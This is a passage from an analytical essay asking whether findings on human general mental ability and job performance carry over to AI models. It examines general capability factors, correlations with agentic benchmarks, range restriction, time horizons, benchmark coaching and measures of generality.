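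The results also depended on who reported the behaviour. People with higher GMA admitted to as much bad behaviour as anyone else, but supervisors and other observers reported less of it from them. Perhaps they are better at hiding it. Supervisors might also give good performers the benefit of the doubt, or people with lower GMA might under-report what they do. The first explanation would be the most worrying for autonomous work, where there are fewer chances to notice bad behaviour.

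Ability may affect rule-breaking in some people even though the average correlation is near zero. In *The Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability*, Harris combined conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability into a single trait called stability. In two studies, stability predicted counterproductive behaviour most strongly among people with low GMA. Higher ability may therefore keep some people from misbehaving when their personalities would otherwise lead them to. It would make little difference to people who were unlikely to misbehave anyway, which could help to explain why the average correlation is so small.

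An employer deciding whom to trust without supervision should therefore consider personality as well as GMA. Conscientiousness is especially relevant, since Wilmot says it predicts the absence of counterproductive behaviour very well.

### Should the argument mention autonomy?

The human evidence gives little support to the claim that ability matters more when people work autonomously. The studies showing that ability predicts performance better in more complex jobs didn't measure autonomy. Morgeson and colleagues' result is about how broadly people define their jobs, not whether ability predicts performance better when they work without supervision. Situational strength theory, which holds that personality matters more when people have more freedom in how they act, has good support, but that freedom could make ability either more or less important.

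The argument would be safer if it referred only to complex work. One could plausibly defend keeping "autonomous" by arguing that unsupervised workers must solve problems without instructions. But this is a separate assumption about what the work requires, and the validity studies don't support it. The evidence on autonomy better supports a different prediction, that workers' habits and dispositions matter more when nobody tells them what to do.

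## Do AI models with more general capability succeed more often as agents?

More capable models do succeed more often as agents when we compare models that differ widely in capability. Across 156 models, general capability correlates at about .8 with success on two agentic benchmarks, far above the correlations between GMA and job performance. Part of this correlation probably arises because newer and larger models do better at nearly everything. Among models of similar capability, general benchmark scores seem to predict poorly which will be the best agent. There is also no sign that general capability matters more for agentic tasks than for other tasks, even though the complexity gradient might lead us to expect it to.

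### Is there a general capability factor?

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor among 591 models, the number left after they removed near-copies from 3,862 in a public repository. The correlations among their 12 tests were all positive and averaged .73, compared with .45 to .50 for people. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in human samples.

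The factor may look stronger in models partly because of the tests. Models don't get tired, so researchers can make the scores very reliable by asking hundreds of questions. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was only .63. Three of the tests measured knowledge of different subjects, but their correlations with each other were .98 or .99, so including all three was close to counting one test three times. None of the 12 tests was agentic.

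A later paper, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), found an even stronger factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, two of them agentic. The factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading (its correlation with the factor) above .76.

Krakauer found that the strength of the factor changed over time. He compared models released in the same period on four benchmarks of general knowledge, school maths, competition maths and coding:

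| Period | Models | Variance explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He links the drop to 64% with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and do especially well at hard maths and science. This is plausible, but the 64% comes from only four models. Four models' scores can vary along at most three independent dimensions, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. The best models were also approaching the maximum score on some of these benchmarks, which leaves little real difference to measure.

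When Krakauer added models in order of release and kept the earlier ones, the share stayed above 90%. So the factor seems to have weakened among models of the same period, but not across all models. Range restriction could explain some of this, since models released within a few months of each other differ less than models released years apart.

### Does the factor measure an ability?

A strong factor shows that the same models tend to do well on different benchmarks, but it doesn't explain why. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such factors are often stand-ins for model size, which is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). Developers choose this number, which strongly affects scores on most tasks, and it has no close equivalent in human populations.

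Kearns tested the idea on 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks was .64, but it fell to .48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted. In an ordinary factor analysis, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. Model size explained about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns then fitted a statistical model that included model size and put the scores on a logistic scale, which stretches out differences near 0 and 100%. This analysis found three factors instead of a dominant one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

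This seems like good evidence that a single factor can be misleading, but weaker evidence that size is the reason. When Kearns used the logistic scale without including size, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so it seems to come mostly from the change of scale. Kearns's model also allows the factors to correlate with each other, so a general factor could still exist in those correlations.

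It is also unclear whether we should remove the effect of size. If larger models do better because they have learned more, removing size also removes part of the ability we want to measure. Similarly, in a group of children aged 5 to 15, age would explain much of the variation in test scores, but the older children really would be better at reading and arithmetic. But we couldn't use the correlations across all ages to predict which ten-year-old will do best at arithmetic. Most comparisons between AI models are probably more like the mixed-age group, while a company choosing among the latest models is comparing the equivalent of ten-year-olds.

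Kearns objects more broadly that AI models may not form a population in the usual sense. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal testing, and each generation quickly replaces the last. Krakauer adds that developers train models on overlapping text and try to improve their scores on known benchmarks. By contrast, nobody designs people to do well on intelligence tests such as the Wechsler scales. Even if a factor found among today's models is real, it could therefore change when developers change their methods.

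Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning the knowledge and skills that models learned in training. Achievement might still predict agentic success, since on Hunter's account human ability also affects job performance largely through job knowledge. But we should expect achievement to help less with tasks unlike anything in the training data.

A high general score doesn't guarantee that a model has simple skills. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted a memory test in which players search boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes they have already ruled out. On the harder picture version, 11 people who could see a full record of their moves averaged .96 out of 1, while GPT-5 averaged .63 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored close to zero. When the researchers added a text description of the boxes, GPT-5 rose to .99, although the text contained no new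 information. A person who could answer graduate-level science questions would almost certainly find the picture version easy. The general factor can therefore coexist with gaps that would be very strange in a person, though these models are from 2025 and newer ones may do better.

These objections matter less for premise 4, that models differ along a general capability factor, than for the claim that this factor plays the same part among models as GMA does among people. Premise 4 needs only the correlations, which are strong. The other claim needs evidence that the factor predicts agentic work.

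### Do agentic scores follow the factor?

The best available evidence comes from the two agentic benchmarks in Haznitrama and colleagues' analysis. Terminal-Bench gives models realistic tasks to carry out through a computer's command line. τ-Bench has them act as customer service agents, for example for a shop or an airline. These are the loadings of all ten benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Main content | Loading |
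|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | .943 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | .926 |
| SciCode | Code for scientific research | .922 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | .875 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | .870 |
| IFBench | Following precise instructions | .861 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks (agentic) | .834 |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions on many subjects | .825 |
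| τ-Bench | Customer service (agentic) | .818 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | .768 |

The factor accounts for about 70% of the variance in Terminal-Bench scores and 67% in τ-Bench scores (the squared loadings). These figures are slightly circular, because the two agentic benchmarks helped to define the factor. But the circularity makes little difference if the one-factor model is right. In that case, the other loadings imply that a simple average of the eight non-agentic benchmarks would correlate at .98 with the factor, and therefore at .98 × .834 = .82 with Terminal-Bench and .98 × .818 = .80 with τ-Bench.

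A correlation of .8 is much higher than the roughly .5 that the military studies found between cognitive tests and hands-on performance. It supports the first half of premise 1 for AI models, at least across a large and varied set of them.

The evidence gives less support to the second half of premise 1, the complexity gradient. The two agentic benchmarks rank seventh and ninth out of ten by loading, and the other eight have an average loading of .87. We might expect the agentic benchmarks to rank highest if general capability mattered more in agentic work. Their low rankings don't show that it matters less, because scores on agentic benchmarks may contain more random error or depend on the harness, and either would lower the loadings. Difficult benchmarks can also have low loadings because many models score close to zero on them. Humanity's Last Exam, which isn't agentic, has the lowest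 loading of the ten.

The analysis also gives little support for a separate agentic ability. The one-factor model implies that scores on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, correlate more strongly with scores on GPQA Diamond, a science exam (.79), than with scores on τ-Bench, a customer service test (.68). But Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench are the only agentic benchmarks in the analysis, so a smaller agentic factor would be hard to detect.

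### Why did APTBench find almost no relationship?

Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared 12 models' scores on general benchmarks with their scores on agentic benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software problems. The correlations were weak, and most were negative. Six models scored between 86 and 88 on a general knowledge benchmark, but their scores on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 30 points. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on school maths and two rivals scored above 92, but all three were about equally good at fixing software.

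The two studies are less contradictory than they look. Qin and colleagues took the general scores from base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to follow instructions. The agentic scores came from later versions of the same models that had received this training. Developers train models differently at this stage, and some put much more effort into agentic tasks. So the result mainly shows that we can't easily predict an agent's success from an early version of the model. This is a bit like predicting how well apprentices will work from tests they took before each went to a different training school.

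Range restriction is probably important too. Most of the models scored between 80 and 90 on the knowledge and maths benchmarks. Suppose that the correlation between general capability and an agentic benchmark is .83 across all models, but that the spread of general capability in a small group is only a quarter as large. The correlation in the small group is then

*r*₂ = *ur* / √(1 − (1 − *u*²)*r*²) = .25 × .83 / √(1 − .9375 × .69) = .35

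With 12 models, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of .35 runs from about −.28 to .77. Some comparisons had fewer than 12 models because developers had not published every score. A weak or negative result is therefore quite possible even if the relationship across all models is strong. The 20 correlations that Qin and colleagues calculated provide less evidence than 20 independent correlations would, because they all come from the same few models.

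Agentic scores contain errors, much like supervisors' ratings. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

However, a company choosing between similar models shouldn't correct for range restriction. Like an employer choosing between similar applicants, it may find that small differences in general scores barely help it predict which model will be the best agent.

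Qin and colleagues instead built a test closer to the work. They turned records of successful agents and people into questions that a base model can answer, such as which step to take next or which piece of code contains the bug. Scores on these questions correlated positively, and much more strongly, with later scores on SWE-bench Verified. Some of this correlation may come from overlap, because they built some of the software questions from another version of SWE-bench. But their questions about online research also predicted success at fixing software, which overlap can't easily explain.

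This is similar to the finding that work samples and other job-specific methods predict human performance at least as well as GMA does. The skills involved could still be broad, though. Qin and colleagues published average scores on software engineering and online research for 14 base models. From their figures, the correlation between the two is about .92, and it is still about .77 among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters. They also noticed that a few models did well on every agentic benchmark, and they suggest that these models might have a general agentic ability. That ability could equally be general capability that the older benchmarks no longer detected because they had become too easy.

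### Is it only progress over time?

Two well-known measures illustrate how general capability and agentic success rise together. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The table combines index values from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* with horizons from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

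| Model | Released | Epoch index | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 minutes |

GPT-5's horizon is 61 times as long as GPT-4's, or 5.9 doublings, while the index rose by 24.2 points. So the horizon doubled for every 24.2 / 5.9 = 4.1 points on the index. METR later corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20%, the horizon would have doubled for every 4.3 points.

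This is weaker evidence of a relationship than it looks, because we could calculate a similar rate for almost anything that rose between 2023 and 2025. The two models came out 29 months apart, so the horizon also doubled about every five months, and release date fits these two points exactly as well as the index does. The index may also include agentic benchmarks, in which case we would partly be comparing agentic success with itself.

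This is hard to test with newer models. Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model an index of 167, so its time horizon should be about 64 hours at one doubling per 4.1 points. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

A better test would be to remove the time trend and check whether models that are unusually capable for their release date are also unusually good agents. Krakauer did something similar with five general benchmarks. He predicted each model's scores from its release date, then analysed the differences between actual and predicted scores. Release dates explained between 47% and 72% of the variance, depending on the benchmark. After he removed this trend, the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance, down from 90%, and the correlations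 between benchmarks averaged .71.

So general capability reflects more than when each model came out. The remaining correlations also suggest that models specialise to some extent. School maths correlated at .90 with coding, and competition maths at .86 with graduate-level science, but school maths and graduate-level science correlated at only .47.

Krakauer also found mostly negative correlations, averaging −.24, when he removed the first component instead of the time trend. He interprets these as a sign that specialised abilities compete beneath the general factor. But removing the component probably produced most of the negative correlation by itself. The component weighted the five benchmarks nearly equally, so after he removed it, each model's remaining scores had to add up to roughly zero. With five benchmarks, that constraint alone makes the average correlation about −.25.

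None of Krakauer's five benchmarks is agentic, and an equivalent analysis of agentic scores seems to be missing. We can get a rough idea of what it might find. Suppose that general capability correlates at .80 with agentic success, and that release date explains the same share *d* of the variance in both. The correlation without the time trend is then

(.80 − *d*) / (1 − *d*)

This gives .62 with Krakauer's lowest figure for *d*, .47, and .29 with his highest, .72. These are guesses, because the 156 models include different systems from his and we don't know how strongly their agentic scores rose with time. But they suggest that a correlation of .8 could shrink to about the size of the human correlations once we compare models of the same age.

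Comparing models from the same family also reduces the effect of time. Qin and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, all from one developer and one generation. On software engineering questions, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, averaged 24%, about what we would expect from guessing on multiple-choice questions. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 39%, and the 8-billion and 30-billion models both reached 42%. On online research questions, the four models averaged 29%, 41%, 42% and 46%, from smallest to largest.

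Larger models in the family do better, but most of the gain comes from the first step up in size. Qin and colleagues conclude that a model must reach a certain size before it can become a useful agent. It is less certain that the gains level off after that, because the 30-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. The models were also scored on questions about agentic work, not on doing the work.

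Training data matters as well as size. Qwen3-4B scored 59% higher on the software questions than SmolLM3-3B, a model with a similar size and design. Qin and colleagues attribute gaps like this mainly to whether developers chose training data with agents in mind. If they are right, two models of similar size and age can have very different agentic skills, just as two equally able people with different work experience would.

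### How often does an agent have to succeed?

Which model looks like the better agent can depend on the success rate we require. METR estimates how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A simple version of the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*₅₀)ᵇ)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls with length. Setting *p* to 80% gives

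*h*₈₀ = *h*₅₀ / 4^(1/*b*)

Here are two invented models:

| Model | 50% horizon | *b* | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 hours | 0.5 | 15 minutes |
| B | 2 hours | 1 | 30 minutes |

Model A looks twice as good as Model B at the 50% level but half as good at the 80% level. A sometimes completes very long tasks but often fails at fairly short ones, while B is more dependable. If A scores higher on general capability, general capability predicts agentic success at the 50% level but not at the 80% level. Someone who checks every result might prefer A, because a failed attempt does little harm, but B is safer for a company that wants an agent to pay invoices overnight.

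The 50% and 80% horizons may also grow at different rates. METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. But the 89-day figure predates METR's correction, and the two estimates may cover different models, so the different success rates may not explain the gap in doubling times.

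The choice between full and partial credit raises a similar problem. Suppose that a task has 20 steps, that a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and that it can't fix its mistakes. Partial credit rewards each correct step, while full credit requires all 20:

| Chance of getting each step right | Average partial credit | Chance of full credit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 36% |
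| 99% | 99% | 82% |

Models that score almost the same when partial credit is given can score very differently when only fully completed tasks count. Qin and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in practice, with complex tasks amplifying small differences in reasoning, training data and design. Real agents can often notice and correct their errors, so the gaps between them should usually be smaller than in the table.

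This could look like a complexity gradient. Raising per-step success from 95% to 99% adds 4 points on a one-step task and 46 points on a 20-step task, so better models pull further ahead when tasks are long. But the models stay in the same order on both tasks, so general capability predicts which model comes first no better on the long task than on the short one.

### Does success on benchmarks extend to open-ended work?

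Benchmarks need tasks with clear answers, so they leave out much of what makes complex human work difficult. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tried a more realistic test with two case studies. They took research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar results when it was tested on one of the papers.

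Acceptance by experts in the subject is a much harder standard than passing automatic tests, and it resembles how people judge professional work. The agents succeeded at the engineering both times, but the experts accepted neither piece of research. A benchmark that scored only the code would have recorded two successes.

Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the experts may have been stricter with research on their own questions than other reviewers would be. Both models were also highly capable, so the study can't show whether general capability helps with open-ended research. A weaker model might have failed at the engineering, in which case general capability would matter a great deal even though neither strong model produced acceptable research. To find out, researchers would need to give the same questions to models that differ widely in general capability and have experts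 judge the results without knowing which model produced them.

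## Does a stronger correlation mean that success will rise with capability?

A stronger correlation doesn't necessarily mean that success will rise with capability. It lets us rank people or models more reliably, but we can't infer from it how much more the better ones achieve, or whether making one of them more capable would have the same effect. In human work, the gain from ability seems to be larger in complex jobs, mainly because workers' output varies more in those jobs. But that finding comes from comparing different people at one time, and the argument about AI agents also has to cover what happens when a better model replaces a worse one.

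### The same gain can produce different correlations

Suppose that an extra standard deviation of GMA adds one unit of output in each of two jobs. Luck, motivation and everything else also make output vary, with a standard deviation of 3.18 units in the first job and 1.73 in the second. If *b* is the gain from ability and *s* is this residual spread, the correlation between ability and output is

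*r* = *b* / √(*b*² + *s*²)

This gives a correlation of .30 in the first job and .50 in the second. An employer can predict individual workers' output much better in the second job, but the same difference in ability raises output equally in both. Part of the complexity gradient could therefore come from differences in noise rather than in ability's effect on output.

The gain from ability can also differ between jobs with the same correlation. If ability adds two units in a third job, twice as much as in the first, and the residual spread is 6.36, the correlation is again .30. So the flat correlations in the later GATB studies don't rule out larger gains from ability in complex work.

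For AI benchmarks too, we need the spread of scores as well as the correlation to know whether capability matters more for agents. Agentic benchmarks correlate slightly less with the general capability factor than most other benchmarks do, but their scores could still rise more with capability. Suppose that models' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points on a science exam and 20 points on an agentic benchmark, and that the correlations with general capability are .9 and .8. An extra standard deviation of capability then adds 4.5 points on the exam and 16 on the agentic benchmark.

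### Output varies more in complex jobs

*Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity* (Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, 1990) estimated that spread for people, using measures of individual workers' output. The standard deviation was about 19% of average output in simple jobs, 32% in medium-complexity jobs and 48% in complex jobs, excluding sales jobs, where it was considerably larger. In a complex job, a worker one standard deviation above average therefore produces about 48% more than the average worker, compared with about 19% more in a simple job.

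Multiplying the spread by the validity of GMA gives the extra output we should expect from one standard deviation of ability. The answer depends on whose validities we use:

| Validities (simple, medium, complex) | Simple jobs | Medium jobs | Complex jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter and Hunter (.39, .50, .56) | 7% | 16% | 27% |
| Salgado and Moscoso (.32, .44, .50) | 6% | 14% | 24% |
| Sackett and colleagues' average (.31 throughout) | 6% | 10% | 15% |
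| Later GATB studies, corrected for rating error (.23, .27, .21) | 4% | 9% | 10% |

The gain rises with complexity in every row, even the last, where the correlation is slightly lower in complex jobs than in simple ones. With Hunter and Hunter's validities, the gain is 3.6 times as large in complex jobs as in simple ones. The wider spread of output accounts for a factor of 2.5, and the higher validity for only 1.4. The rise in the gain is better evidence than the validity gradient that ability matters more in complex work.

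The figures for complex jobs, however, assume that validities based mostly on supervisors' ratings also apply to measured output, which is what the spreads are based on. If we use the GATB validities for production records instead, the gains are 4% in simple jobs and 12% in medium ones, but there were no such studies of complex jobs. Hunter and colleagues also adjusted the spreads for range restriction, but that probably matters little here. With the standard formula and Hunter's own estimate of the restriction, the adjustment would add less than a tenth to the spread at any level of job complexity.

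The results also look odd if taken literally, because a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 48 puts about 2% of professionals below zero output. 80,000 Hours' *How good are the best?* (2012) puts the share at 3%. It reports that Hunter and colleagues thought negative output unlikely and concluded that the real distribution stops near zero. In life insurance sales, where the standard deviation is 110% of the average, a bell curve would give 18% of agents negative sales.

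The same article's headline claim is that the best tenth of workers in complex jobs produce eight times as much as the worst tenth. It uses a spread of 45%, which implies a ratio of about 8.5. Using the 48% in Hunter and colleagues' abstract would raise the ratio to nearly 12, because the worst tenth's output is so close to zero that small changes in it greatly affect the ratio. The gain per standard deviation is a more stable measure of the difference.

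Counting output also ignores quality. The doctor who sees the most patients may not help patients the most. 80,000 Hours thinks that crude measures like this understate how much workers differ. That is plausible, but they could also exaggerate the differences if the fastest workers are careless.

An employer's gain from using a hiring test is the test's validity (its correlation with job performance) multiplied by the spread of output among workers and by how far above average the hired workers score. Schmidt and Hunter point out in their 1998 review that only the validity is a property of the test. The spread of output depends on the job, and the hired workers' scores depend on how selective the employer can be. If an employer hires the better-scoring half of its applicants, they will average about .80 standard deviations above the mean. With a validity of .31, that adds about 12% to output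 in complex jobs and 5% in simple ones. A company choosing among AI models could do the same calculation, but it would gain little from even a perfect predictor if all the models completed about the same share of its tasks.

### Differences between people and changes within them

People who exercise a lot tend to have a lower resting pulse than people who don't, but anyone's pulse goes up during exercise. The first fact is a comparison between people and the second is a comparison of one person at different times, so we could not have inferred the second from the first.

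All the validity coefficients for GMA come from comparing different people. If Anna scores higher than Ben, she will probably do better at the job, but the coefficients don't show how much Ben would improve if something raised his ability to Anna's level, or whether anything could raise it.

This problem also affects what g means. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden's *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) argues that we can treat a factor such as g as a cause of differences in test scores between people, but not of an individual's score. One pair of people might differ in g because one has a better memory and the other had worse schooling, and another pair because one notices patterns faster. There may be no single thing inside each person that goes up or down. To draw conclusions about individuals, a researcher has to model the processes within them.

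Peter Molenaar made the point more generally in 2004, using the mathematics of ergodic processes. Results about a population apply to each of its members only if every member follows the same process and that process doesn't change over time. According to MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology*, a page on a research methods website, he thought it extremely unlikely that psychological data would meet these conditions. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell conclude that when the conditions fail, researchers should study variation within individuals directly.

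A succession of AI models fails both conditions. Developers change their methods from one model to the next, and the whole series has a strong upward trend. That doesn't make comparisons between models useless, since Molenaar's conditions are for population results to carry over in full, and the direction of an effect can carry over when its size doesn't. But the size is easy to get wrong. Suppose that a model's agentic success is *α* + *βx*, where *x* is its general capability, *β* is the effect of raising capability alone, and *α* covers everything else that helps, such as practice with tools. If we compare different models, the slope we find is

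*β* + cov(*α*, *x*) / var(*x*)

The second term is the extra advantage that tends to come with general capability. Suppose models one unit higher in capability have a task completion rate 10 percentage points higher. If 6 of those points come from additional agentic training their developers gave them, raising capability alone would add only 4. The correlation between capability and success could still be very high.

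### Can scores rise without ability?

Average IQ scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, by roughly three points a decade. Over fifty years that is 15 points, or one standard deviation. If the validity is .31, we might expect this gain to have raised workers' performance by about a third of a standard deviation. Supervisors' ratings can't show whether it did, because supervisors compare workers with their colleagues, who belong to much the same generation.

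The gains between generations were large on tests of abstract reasoning, such as completing a grid of shapes, and small on vocabulary and arithmetic. When two people of the same generation differ by 15 points, the higher scorer usually knows more words and is better at arithmetic, but a generation that scored 15 points above its grandparents was only slightly better at either. The rise over time therefore differed in kind from the differences between people that define g. It may still have been a real improvement in some kinds of thinking, perhaps because of longer schooling.

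Coaching provides cleaner evidence, because the same people take the tests before and after. Te Nijenhuis and colleagues compared how much scores rose on different tests with how well each test measures g, and found that the gains were largely unrelated to g. Coached people mostly got better at the tests without gaining the general ability that the tests normally indicate. The method isn't conclusive, since large gains in a few narrow skills could hide a small gain in g. But we shouldn't expect a worker who gains seven points from a practice course to perform like someone who reached the same score without one.

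Coaching need not weaken the correlation, either. If a course raises everyone's score by seven points without improving anyone's work, the correlation between scores and performance stays the same. But the argument about AI depends on the inference that raising scores will raise performance, and in this case that inference fails.

Developers do something like coaching when they train models towards benchmarks. A model might learn the format of the questions, or even the answers, and gain little else. Or it might learn skills that it can use elsewhere, which would make the training more like a good education than a practice course. We can't tell which has happened from the benchmark score alone.

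Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that benchmarks meant to measure intelligence, such as the ARC-AGI puzzles, fail to predict how well models do practical tasks, and that optimising for them could lead developers away from what users need. Models that did better on ARC-AGI were not always the ones people preferred on LMArena, a site where users compare models' answers. This is fairly weak evidence about agents, because the paper shows the mismatch in charts of a limited set of models and people may prefer an answer for its style. The correlation of about .8 between general capability and agentic benchmarks comes from many more models and from outcomes closer to real work.

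The human findings suggest a way to check whether a new model is more capable in general. If it is, it should improve most on the benchmarks that best reflect the general factor, including those its developer didn't aim for. Gains concentrated on a few popular benchmarks look more like coaching. Krakauer found that reasoning models improved especially in hard maths and science, which is a mild warning sign of coaching, although those models may just have learned to reason better in the subjects where answers are easiest to check.

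### Models are a strange population

Psychologists usually calculate g from hundreds or thousands of people who differ moderately in ability and grew up more or less independently. There are few AI models, many are closely related, and the best are far more capable than the worst. Each of these differences affects what a correlation means.

A correlation is less certain when it is estimated from fewer models. With 156 independent models, a correlation of .80 has a 95% confidence interval of about .74 to .85. But models that share a developer, training data or an earlier version are not independent. If the 156 models provided only as much information as 20 independent ones, the interval would be .55 to .92.

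Differences between model families can also create a correlation. Imagine two model families of equal size. Within each family, general capability and agentic success are unrelated, but the newer family is three standard deviations ahead on both because its developer improved everything at once. If we pool the two families, the correlation is .69. Testing a thousand models from each would make that figure very precise, but it would still only compare one developer's old methods with its new ones. Removing near-copies, as Ilić and Gignac did, doesn't solve this problem, because models can be quite different and still share most of their training data.

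A wide range of capability raises the correlation even when families play no part. In the first job from the start of this section, ability adds one unit of output per standard deviation and the correlation is .30. If workers varied five times as much in ability, with the same gain per unit and the same residual spread, the correlation would be 5 / √(25 + 10.1) = .84, about as high as the correlations between general capability and agentic benchmarks. We therefore can't conclude from those correlations that capability matters more for agents than for people, because the models may just differ more in capability than workers do.

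### Capability and generality in a single system

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021) avoid the problems of an odd population by defining capability and generality for one system at a time. They start with a measure of how difficult each task is, such as the number of steps it takes, and plot the system's success rate *ψ*(*h*) at each difficulty *h*. Capability is the area under the curve:

*Ψ* = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*

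Generality measures how consistently the system solves the easier tasks before it starts to fail. It is 1/*S*, where the spread *S* is

*S* = √(2∫ *hψ*(*h*) d*h* − *Ψ*²)

Here are three invented models, tested on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

| Model | What it solves | Capability | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing harder | 5 | 0 |
| B | Half of the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 |
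| C | Nothing up to difficulty 5, everything harder | 5 | 7.1 |

The three are equally capable by this definition, but A is perfectly general and C is the least general a model with that capability can be. This difference could matter for agents that do long projects. If a project has 20 steps, all with difficulty below 5, A always completes it. B completes it about once in a million attempts if its failures are independent and it can't correct them. But on a single task of difficulty 8, B succeeds half the time and A never does.

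Dhar and colleagues adopt the idea and recommend evaluating AI models for generality instead of intelligence. However, their formula measures how far the difficulties of a model's successes spread around their own average, so it gives A and C the same generality. It can't distinguish a model that solves only the easy tasks from one that solves only the hard ones, although making that distinction is much of the original measure's purpose.

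Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found a correlation of only .03 between capability and generality among 496 people who attempted a set of maze-tracing puzzles. About 13% of the participants did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. No single factor explained more than 12% of the variance in the answers, yet some individuals were very general. So a population can lack a strong general factor and still contain general individuals. A population with a strong factor may also contain a few specialists.

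They also compared 48 people with 12 computer programs at continuing a series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. These programs solved some difficult series that fitted their method and missed simple ones that didn't. In an image recognition test, by contrast, capability and generality rose together, with a correlation of .92 across humans, monkeys and six neural networks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the narrow range of difficulty in that test may have produced much of the correlation.

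These results show that the two can diverge, but not how often they do in current AI models. The letter-series programs were specialised in a way that language models aren't, and each test covered a single kind of problem. The measure also depends on the difficulty scale. A model may look erratic because different problems are hard for it than for the people who designed the scale. That would still be a problem for someone using the model as an agent, because its failures would be hard to anticipate.

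### Beyond the top of the human range

Among people, performance seems to keep improving as ability rises, without levelling off. Coward and Sackett (1990) examined a large set of GATB studies and found a curved relation between ability and job performance about as often as chance would produce one. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) studied later life outcomes, including education and careers, and found no level beyond which greater ability stopped helping.

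Relations in personnel psychology are not always linear. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2012) examines curved relations between personality traits and job performance, and notes that hiring the highest scorers first assumes a linear relation. For GMA, that assumption seems safe within the range researchers have studied.

The evidence is strong for people of middling ability, reasonable for clever people, and close to non-existent for the very cleverest. On a bell curve, about one person in 740 scores more than three standard deviations above the mean, so even a sample of 50,000 would include fewer than 70 of them. The GATB workers were also mostly in jobs that didn't require a degree.

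IQ scores mean little beyond the human range. Test designers set them by ranking people against each other, with 15 points to each standard deviation. Fewer than one person in ten billion would score 200, so there is nobody to compare that score with. To say that performance rises in a straight line up to 200 and beyond, we would need a measure of ability that didn't depend on how many people have it.

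Different curves can also look alike in the middle of the capability range and separate at higher levels. Suppose an agent's success rate is 27% one unit below average capability, 50% at the average and 73% one unit above. A straight line through these points predicts 119% at three units above, which is impossible, while an S-shaped curve through the same points predicts 95%. Between the first and last points, the line and the curve never differ by more than about a percentage point, so researchers studying only models in that range could hardly tell them apart.

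Unlike success rates, output may have no ceiling, so a straight line could predict too little. Using Hunter and Hunter's validity, each extra standard deviation of ability adds 27% of average output in complex jobs. If output follows a log-normal distribution, which can't go below zero, each standard deviation instead multiplies output by about 1.29. The two predictions nearly match at one standard deviation above average. At ten, the straight line predicts 3.7 times the output of a person of average ability, and the log-normal version predicts nearly 13 times. We can't determine from evidence about human workers which prediction is closer for a system far outside their range, or whether something else would limit its output first.

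### Could one cause explain both patterns?

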